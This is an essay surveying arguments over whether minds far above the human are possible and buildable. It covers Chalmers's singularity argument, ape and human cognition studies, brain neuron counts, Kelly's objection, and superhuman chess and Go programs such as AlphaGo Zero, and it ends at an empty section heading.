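# Whether Minds Far Above the Human Are Possible, and Whether Science Can Make Them

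## What the two premises claim

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human mind. The idea usually comes up in connection with the "technological singularity", the prospect that machines cleverer than people will design machines cleverer than themselves, and that this process will then continue beyond human control. Scientists and philosophers have discussed this prospect since the 1960s. Much of the discussion is about when it might happen and whether people would survive it, and both questions assume two simpler claims.

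The possibility premise is that the laws of nature allow minds fundamentally more capable than human minds. The production premise is that science and technology can make minds as far above ours as ours are above those of other animals. The production premise implies the possibility premise, since nobody can make an impossible thing, but the possibility premise could be true even if the production premise is false. People might never manage to build a mind more capable than ours, or they might build minds somewhat better than ours and get stuck long before the gap was as wide as the one between a person and a mouse.

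### Possible and still out of reach

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a good example of the difference between what can exist and what people can make. The water of Niagara Falls, in exactly the arrangement it had over the last ten minutes, is physically possible, because it just existed. But people may never be able to produce that arrangement again on purpose. The phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" identifies the arrangement but doesn't specify where any drop should go. Even with a very detailed description, an engineer would need to control tiny particles, and chaotic motion would soon make the copy diverge from the original.

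AI Impacts thinks, in a single sentence on the point, that neither difficulty affects minds, presumably because the waterfall has to match one exact arrangement, whereas somebody building a mind can stop at any design that thinks well enough. A further example, which AI Impacts puts in a footnote, is harder to dismiss. A hash function turns an input into a short string of characters. Many inputs might produce a given string, and anyone could check a candidate instantly, but finding one is practically impossible. Minds far above ours could likewise be easy to recognise from their work but too rare among possible designs for any search to find.

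Against this, AI Impacts argues that current methods already produce systems that recognise images and write human-like language. These systems do the same sort of thing that people do, so it would be surprising if matching people at those tasks needed wholly different methods. This is a reasonable argument about reaching the human level, but it gives less support for going beyond it, because there is no natural example of a mind above that level.

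AI Impacts argues that minds far above the human are possible. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, though strictly the proof is the whole human population, since no single brain can do every job that some human can do. AI Impacts knows of no reason to think the brain is near the limit of possible intelligence, except at particular tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. Brains also developed under limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head, which don't bind machines in the same way.

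### From Good to Chalmers

The wording of the claims goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers date to 1965, begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes that definition at the start of his own version of the argument, now the standard one, in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition is demanding about breadth (all activities, any person) but doesn't specify how far the machine must surpass people. Good moves directly from the definition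 to the explosion, which may be why people still treat the two as one claim.

The comparison with animals appears in Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected a change as great as the one that separates humans from the lower animals, and named four routes by which science might bring it about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
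- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces so close that the person using the computer counts as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

Vinge had little doubt that if people could make a machine equal to a human, they could make a better one soon afterwards. He allowed that this might never happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But he also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because the economic and military advantages would defeat any ban. Neither premise depends on this further claim about what people will choose to build.

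Chalmers turned all this into an argument with explicit steps, so that a critic would have to choose which one to deny. He uses AI for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, AI+ for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and AI++ for intelligence at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue about the paper, has an ant in place of the mouse. The distance is not a precise one.) The argument runs:

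1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Every step of the argument carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. With this condition, the argument is about what people and their machines could make, which is the subject of the production premise.

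Chalmers supports the claim that there will be AI by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to simulate it closely. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so designers who can plan should be able to produce it too. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined. According to this objection, intelligence might evolve almost nowhere in the universe, and the few beings that had it would still find that evolution had produced them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves defended the evolutionary argument, partly on the ground that intelligence has evolved more than once on Earth, and concluded that its evolution on a planet like this one is not exceedingly improbable.

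The move from AI to AI+ assumes an extendible method, Chalmers's term for a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Computer programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look extendible. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is copying a brain into a computer, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. The assumption is fairly modest, since the method only has to produce a system slightly more intelligent than the best human.

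The move from AI+ to AI++ requires a much stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let AI₀ be the makers, AI₁ the first system that exceeds them, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to theirs. If the thesis holds, AI₁ can design an AI₂ that exceeds it by the same ratio, AI₂ can design an AI₃, and after n generations intelligence is δⁿ times the original. If each generation gains 10 per cent and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses for illustration, 49 generations are enough to reach AI++.

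Chalmers also describes how this could go wrong. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. However long that series runs, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. So the same first step could lead to AI++ or to something slightly better than a clever human, and an observer of that step could not tell which. Chalmers regards this as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to the product. His example is Alan Turing, who helped give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is weaker than it looks, because the thesis is about how intelligent the product is, and Turing's computers were important but not more intelligent than Turing.

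### What "more capable" means

Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces or is disposed to produce. He does this to avoid an old dispute over whether a machine could reproduce human behaviour and still lack understanding, or a mind at all. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that it could. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he does not want his argument to depend on that, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

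Readers who think a mind must understand will find that, on this reading, the premises are about something a little different from minds. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised a similar worry, and Chalmers replied that the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. That seems plausible for a simulated brain, but it is less obvious for a system built in a quite different way.

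Chalmers also stipulates that extra speed, with nothing else changed, is not extra intelligence. Vinge had drawn a similar line between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs fast, and a "strong" form that is more than that, and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, gives the fullest classification. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any one mind. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that it is at least as fast as a human mind.

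"Fundamentally more capable" has to mean better in quality. If a fast mind only achieves sooner what people would have achieved anyway, it differs from us only in time. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because Bostrom holds that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so that all of them have the same "indirect reach". Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and thinks it would stand to us at least as a human stands to a dog. That seems right about the being's power, but it is doubtful that the example shows a different kind of mind, since people had already achieved the same result. The harder question is whether there are results that people could not reach with any amount of time.

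### The explosion and the dates

People can accept the production premise without expecting an intelligence explosion, which is only one way it could come true. Awret reports that the economist Robin Hanson agrees with all three of Chalmers's steps but thinks slower growth would also lead to AI++ given enough time, because IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture accumulates. Chalmers answers that 300 years at that rate would add 90 IQ points, which is AI+ at best. He and Hanson disagree about the pace and mechanism, but hardly at all about what can be made.

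*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, describes a singularity hypothesis as one that specifies a quantity and claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. A critic can deny the acceleration and the discontinuity without denying either premise.

The premises are also separate from predictions about dates, although writers often attach them. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later dropped that estimate. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and Muehlhauser (2012) includes "before 2100" in the first of the claims he examines. Missed dates are weak evidence against the production premise, just as a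 long, fruitless search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

### Ways to reject the premises

Critics have five main grounds, and they do different amounts of damage.

- There is no common scale of intelligence, only many separate abilities, so "as far above us as we are above a mouse" has no definite meaning.
- Humans are already at or near the top of what any mind can do.
- The mind is not a mechanism, so engineers cannot build one.
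- Makers cannot exceed themselves, because (as the AI researcher Igor Aleksander holds) designing a mind better than one's own would take complete knowledge of one's own.
- Returns diminish, so that each improvement leads to a smaller one and the series stalls.

Only the claim that humans are at the top directly contradicts the possibility premise. Someone who denies that the mind is a mechanism can still believe in minds above ours, as theologians long have, and reject only the production premise. If the objection about scale holds, both premises are meaningless rather than false. Chalmers responds by replacing "intelligence" with a particular ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, along with any other abilities that increase with it.

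It is hard to establish how many people hold each of these views. Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries, and in his 2012 reply he sorted them, leaving out the philosopher Richard Brown's. About four thought a singularity likely, about eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic to the idea, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. These figures don't measure support for the views discussed here, because the contributors were not a representative sample and Chalmers was counting attitudes to the intelligence explosion. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the seven, saw little reason to think AI++ possible. Yet he allowed for hundreds of AI+ systems, and he thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs were also the maximum possible. Chalmers agreed that this would be surprising, but admitted that he had no "knockdown argument"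 that AI++ is possible.

Surveys of AI researchers reach more people, but they tend to ask when advanced AI will arrive. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the main American AI association, asking only when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses. Etzioni wanted a better source than the four older surveys that Bostrom had combined. He reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that those surveys gave human-level AI a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Korzekwa (2024) and co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents' aggregate forecast was that, if science continues undisrupted, unaided machines have a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans in every possible task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

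Anyone who gives a machine a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2047 should, to be consistent, give it at least a 50 per cent chance of being possible to make. The forecasts therefore imply a minimum for how likely researchers think each machine is to be possible, which is about 90 per cent for AI in the older surveys and 50 per cent for AI+ in the 2024 one. They imply no minimum for AI++, because a machine could outperform every human at every task and still be nowhere near as far above us as we are above a mouse.

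## The chimpanzee and the human: what the gap between species consists of

The production premise is stated in units of the distance between people and other animals, so it matters what that distance consists of. Chalmers chose the mouse for comparison, but most of the useful research is about chimpanzees, one of our two closest living relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago, and whatever separates the two minds arose after that. Knowing what changed would give some idea of what it would take to produce another change of that size.

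### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with their human carers. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward while an experimenter moved it. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated.

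The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations of human ability. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on everything. If humans have a special talent for learning from one another, children too young for school should have been ahead on the social tasks only. These are the average shares of correct answers, with a few of the single tasks:

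| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results do not support the general intelligence explanation. However, they noted that the children also did better on the three physical tasks where they had to judge a cause before acting. So the human speciality might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

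Some of the figures are uncertain. The stick task was a single trial. A lucky guess was possible on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing tends to hide differences, so the tie on the physical tasks may be a little less close than it looks. People also designed and ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children, though the children were reportedly shyer than the apes during testing.

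More importantly, the study compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten, so it doesn't measure the gap between adults, which is enormous on physical problems too. It does suggest where the gap starts. At two and a half, a child handles objects about as well as a chimpanzee but is already far better at learning from other people.

### Counting neurons

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel wanted to know whether it also differs in kind. Textbooks had long said it has 100 billion neurons, but none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name an original source for the number. Her laboratory broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, counted them, and found an average of 86 billion neurons.

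Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain has about as many neurons as one should expect of a primate brain its size. The expected number depends on the group of mammals. In rodents, brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.5, while in primates it rises roughly in proportion to the number. According to her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a rodent brain with ten times the neurons would be 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain would be only ten or eleven times as heavy. Primates therefore fit far more neurons into a large brain than rodents do, and humans have the largest primate brain. She describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. The cerebral cortex, the outer part that people usually credit with higher thought, holds 19 per cent of our neurons, which is also ordinary for a mammal.

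*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence only places the human number between 61 and 99 billion. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, the ratio is between about 2.2 and 3.5.

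The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5 per cent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. So the claim about numbers holds if it is limited to the cortex, a correction that required the elephant data.

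Researchers also disagree about whether the human cortex has the same proportions as an ape's. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old finding that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel thinks modern measurements have overturned the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large, though she accepts that particular areas within it may have relatively more neurons.

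### More of the same

The simplest reading of this is that humans have more of what chimpanzees have. Herculano-Houzel leans toward this view because she thinks cognitive ability depends mainly on the absolute number of neurons. On this reading, tripling the neurons in a standard primate brain was enough to get from fishing for termites to doing physics.

This would support the production premise. The human count of 86 billion neurons does not look like a natural maximum. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy may have stopped the other apes from growing larger brains, and that our ancestors overcame it. Engineers can add parts and power much more freely than evolution could. A further step as large as the one from chimpanzee to human might take another tripling, or several, of whatever serves as neurons in a machine.

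Nobody knows how much ability tripling a brain's size adds, and in other primates ability doesn't seem to rise steadily with size. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a gorilla's roughly ten times as much. Gorillas outperform capuchins in comparisons of cognitive ability, but by far less than people outperform gorillas, even though the increase in brain size from gorilla to human is much smaller. Either extra size began to add much more ability somewhere above the size of an ape's brain, or something other than size was involved. In the first case, we don't know whether further increases would keep adding as much. In the second, increasing size alone might produce only a very good version of the human mind.

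### A new kind of reasoning

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind, not just in degree as Darwin thought. They accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another, but argue that only humans can think about relations between relations when the things involved look nothing alike. A preschool child, for example, understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Analogy, logical inference and explanation by unseen causes all depend on this ability, and Penn and colleagues find no good evidence of it in any other species.

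They argue largely by reinterpreting experiments that animals seem to pass. In one common test, the subject sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different shapes, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Apes and baboons have passed versions of this test, and there is a report of pigeons doing so. An animal that understands sameness could pass, but so could one that only judges roughly how varied each pair is and chooses the one closest in variety to the first.

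These explanations predict different results when the number of shapes changes. One measure of variety is information entropy, which is 0 if all the items are the same and log₂ *n* if *n* items all differ. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, which is easy to tell from 0, but two different icons have an entropy of only 1. Penn and colleagues describe an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the matching task with sets of 16 icons. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. This hardly affected the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different, as expected if they were judging variety. The experiment tested only two baboons, but pigeons and baboons also find the simpler task of telling "same" from "different" much easier with 16 items than with two.

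Edward Wasserman, whose experiments supplied some of this evidence, was not persuaded that it shows a fixed limit. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), he points out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals might get further if they had the same experiences. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the argument about animals convincing but asks whether the difference comes from external symbol systems, which people learn, rather than from the brain. Penn and colleagues had already claimed that neither language nor culture alone can explain the difference.

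If they are right, another step of the same size would presumably need another new kind of reasoning, and nobody can say what that would be. A mind that can already think about relations between relations may have no comparable step left to take, in which case machines could only reason in the same way, faster or more reliably.

One detail in their theory leaves more room for minds above ours. They compare humans and animals to a "physical symbol system", a device that represents things with symbols and manipulates them by rules, and they say only that humans *approximate* one much better than animals do. Something else could approximate one better still. I wouldn't put much weight on this, though, because ordinary computers are the standard example of physical symbol systems, and a computer running a spreadsheet is not a mind above ours.

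### Culture that accumulates

Herrmann and colleagues favour a different explanation, that humans have the advantage because they learn what other people already know. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is now the best-known advocate of this view. Each generation inherits techniques and adds a few, so people come to rely on know-how that none of them could have worked out alone. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote as opponents, even claimed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Nobody can run that experiment, but the toddlers' scores fit the idea quite well.

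If this is right, most of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from the culture people have accumulated rather than from what a single brain can do unaided. A machine that learned from human culture only as well as we do would start out about level with us. To get far above us, it would have to absorb much more of that culture than any person can, or add to it much faster. A civilisation might also pull further ahead without any improvement in its members' brains.

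On the culture reading, the step from chimpanzee to human also looks like a threshold. Chimpanzees pass on some habits, but they don't seem to build on them as people do. Once a species can build on what it passes on, its knowledge can grow for thousands of years. It's not clear that there is a second such threshold for a machine to cross.

The three readings are partly compatible. Extra neurons might have made a new kind of reasoning possible, which might have made people better at learning from each other. But only the scaling reading suggests a method for going beyond human intelligence, and it is also the least able to explain why such a modest increase in brain size had such large effects.

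### Does the analogy carry over to machines?

The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines*, and in a related reply to critics, that human power comes from a whole set of tools: upright walking, vocal cords, precise hands, and a brain that can acquire culture. A clever head without arms or legs could not escape a lion. He therefore thinks it is deceptive to argue, as people often do, that because a slightly better brain gave humans power over chimpanzees, a slightly better machine would have the same power over humans.

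Vinding also denies that intelligence is a single ingredient that humans have more of. He compares it to a country's GDP, an informative number that sums up countless different things. New technology likewise comes from a huge system of people and machines, and human ingenuity is one part of it. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design chips, and the chips make its computers better at designing chips. That system already surpasses any unaided person, but its abilities haven't grown far beyond everyone else's.

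The chimpanzees' position relative to humans differs from our position relative to a more intelligent machine. Chimpanzees had nothing like human culture when our ancestors began to build it, whereas a new machine would arrive in a world where people already have advanced tools, including other machines.

The best reply begins with a point from the conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor that Vinding was answering: above a certain level of intelligence, a creature gets all the benefits of culture. Herrmann's apes, for example, had lived among people for years, but they copied a demonstrated solution only about one time in ten. Their minds let them make little use of the human culture around them. So even if culture accounts for most of the gap, a difference between minds determined which species ended up on which side of it.

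Differences between minds also matter when everyone has access to the same culture. The mathematician John von Neumann, an example raised in the conversation, achieved far more than an average person could have. Vinding agrees, and says he has never denied that innate differences are important. But he objects that mathematical genius is only one ability among many, and he doubts that von Neumann would have been much good at taking over the world.

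That seems a fair criticism of people who use the analogy to predict how much power a machine would have. It weakens the production premise less, since that premise is about what minds can do. But the reply has its own weakness, because von Neumann was human and his example gives no reason to expect a second gap as wide as the one between species.

### Kelly's objection: there is no ladder

A more radical objection is that no mind can be "above" another. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, makes it in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and there is no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand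 acorns, which no person could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. He expects machines, too, to be better than people at some things and worse at others, and suggests calling them "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

Animal research gives this a good deal of support. Herrmann's chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick, adding quantities and following a reward as it changed places. Researchers have since given the same tests, or parts of them, to many other species, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens performed similarly to great apes. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against describing even large-brained primates as uniformly more intelligent than other mammals. But Herculano-Houzel cites an analysis of non-human primates in which overall brain size was the best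 predictor of a species' cognitive ability. That result depends on being able to rank primates at least roughly, so a rough order may exist within some groups even if there is none for all animals.

Chalmers has an answer that doesn't need any overall ranking. Let *G* measure one specific capacity, such as programming ability, and let *G′* be the highest *G* of any system that a given system could create. His argument then needs three assumptions:

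- People can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
- The proportionality thesis holds for this one capacity, so that among the systems that follow, any gain in *G* brings at least a proportionate gain in *G′*.
- Some other capacity *H* that people care about, such as a form of scientific reasoning, depends on *G* at least loosely: for every level of *H*, there is a level of *G* high enough to guarantee it.

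If all three hold and nothing interferes, *G* keeps rising and *H* eventually rises with it. The argument doesn't require deciding whether one mind is more intelligent than another overall, but it depends on how *G* and *H* are connected. Chalmers admits that abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines, and calls the extent of the connection a substantive open question. For example, a machine could become excellent at programming and remain mediocre at science.

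We can also compare whole minds without a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another at every capacity and better at some, we can reasonably call it more capable without deciding how much each capacity matters. A person with a calculator is more capable in this sense than the same person without one, because they are better at arithmetic and no worse at anything else. Good's ultraintelligent machine would easily meet this standard when compared with a human.

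Kelly would reply that no such machine will exist. He thinks every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match a specialist at each task. He points out that even after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But this is a prediction about what engineers can build, and it makes sense only if "better than us at everything" means something. The prediction is also not very secure, because trade-offs are severe when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain inside a skull, whereas a machine can be given more parts, including separate specialists. And to be better than us at everything, it would have to beat people at each task, but not the best specialist machine.

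Kelly doesn't stick to his claim of meaninglessness. He asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at the maximum, and his list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create an even greater one. Both ideas require some way of comparing minds.

His objection still reveals a serious problem with the wording of the production premise. Humans are not better than other animals at everything, so "as far above ours as ours are above those of other animals" can't mean better at every capacity. An ordering also doesn't measure the size of a gap, since one mind can be better than another in every respect but only slightly better in each. Chalmers notes that even if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, rescaling that measure, for example by taking logarithms, could produce another on which it fails. Unless one of the formal measures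 of intelligence can resolve these problems, no number corresponds to the distance between a person's intelligence and a mouse's.

The comparison makes most sense as a claim about particular kinds of work. People diagnose diseases, navigate with maps and explain events by causes they can't see, and a chimpanzee would not learn to do these things with more time or effort. A machine would be as far above us in this sense if it could do important intellectual work that more time or effort would not let us do. Evidence for this has to be gathered one capacity at a time, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others unless there is reason to think they are linked.

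## Chess and Go programs: machines that outplay their makers

Board games are a good way to compare minds on one ability at a time, because the rules determine who wins and people and programs can play each other directly. Games also help explain headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance, since some games have none and others have a lot.

### Room above the best player

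Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, since no machine, however capable, can beat a player who makes no mistakes.

Checkers has some, but probably not much. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved by computer that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. It has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. Some of their programs worked backwards from the end of the game and found the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Others searched forwards from the start for lines of play that led into this database, ignoring moves that couldn't affect the result.

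The proof makes checkers a "weakly solved" game, meaning that a known strategy guarantees a draw from the starting position. In a strongly solved game, the correct result is known for every position that can arise. In an ultra-weakly solved game, the result from the starting position is known, but no strategy for reaching it is.

The best human player came close to perfect play without any of this. Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly won a title match against Chinook, the group's earlier program. Grandmasters had also guessed for decades that checkers was a draw if both sides played perfectly. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any person, but even a perfect program would mostly draw against a player like Tinsley, winning only after a rare mistake.

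Nobody has solved chess or Go, so the gap between human play and perfect play is unknown. It must be at least as large as the lead programs already have over people.

### Measuring the lead

Chess players measure a lead with Elo ratings. If player A has the rating *R*ᴀ and player B has *R*ʙ, A's expected score in one game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. If A is 800 points behind, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, so *E* = 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. Over a hundred games A should score about one point, perhaps from two draws.

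Magnus Carlsen's 2014 rating of 2882 is the highest official chess rating a human has reached. Independent lists of chess programs, which usually rank Stockfish at or near the top, have rated it above 3500. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen at his best would score about three points in a hundred games against it.

The two lists are hard to compare, though, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. Only games between programs and people could link the two lists, and the top programs now play almost all their rated games against each other, often with different time limits from human tournaments. The exact gap is therefore unreliable, although there is no serious doubt that the programs are stronger.

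Go offers another measure, because a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Playing without them, two of the best players lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, Lee Sedol by 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie by 3–0 a year later, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Shin chose two stones because he thought people couldn't win an even game, while three would give him the advantage, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

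Shin lost the first game and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had suggested beforehand that he might need six stones. The conditions also helped him. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while he thought. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones, and three games are too few to show whether he could.

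Still, the size of the gap in the match depends heavily on how it is measured. The program would win nearly every even game, but its lead may be about 18 points on a board with 361 places to play. Each player makes well over a hundred moves in a long game, so a human who lost an average of about a seventh of a point per move could fall that far behind. The gap between species is very different, since a chimpanzee could not play a competitive game of Go with any number of extra stones.

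### How AlphaGo Zero learned

For most of their history, game programs relied on knowledge that people had put into them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the earlier superhuman chess programs as highly tuned to chess and hard to adapt to anything else. The first versions of AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced as its successor, learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

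1. A neural network starts with random settings, written θ. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*, on a scale from −1 to +1.
2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations. At each branch it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions it has already found beyond that move. *U* is a bonus that is larger for moves that the network rates as likely and smaller for moves that the search has already visited often.
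3. The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move. These choices are usually much stronger than the network's own first guesses, because they take account of what might happen next.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the winner, *z*, as +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the settings to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π. It does this by minimising (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log *p* + *c*‖θ‖², where the last term discourages extreme settings.
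6. If the new network wins more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current best one, it takes over the production of practice games, and the process repeats.

The important step is the comparison between *p*, the network's move probabilities before looking ahead, and π, the probabilities after looking ahead. At every stage, the network learns from the better moves it finds by looking ahead. Once it can choose those moves immediately, looking ahead produces still better ones. The final result *z* keeps the process tied to what wins games.

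AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million practice games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version for 40 days, on 29 million games, and rated it against the earlier programs:

| Program | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | |
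| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero, rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, would score about 87 out of 100 against it, close to the 89 it actually scored. The table also shows that the same network is more than 2,000 points weaker when it plays without looking ahead.

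AlphaGo Zero played Go better than humans, and also differently. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned about "ladders", in which one player chases a line of stones across the board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early. AlphaZero applied the same general method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and grandmasters later studied its chess ideas.

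### Whether makers can exceed themselves

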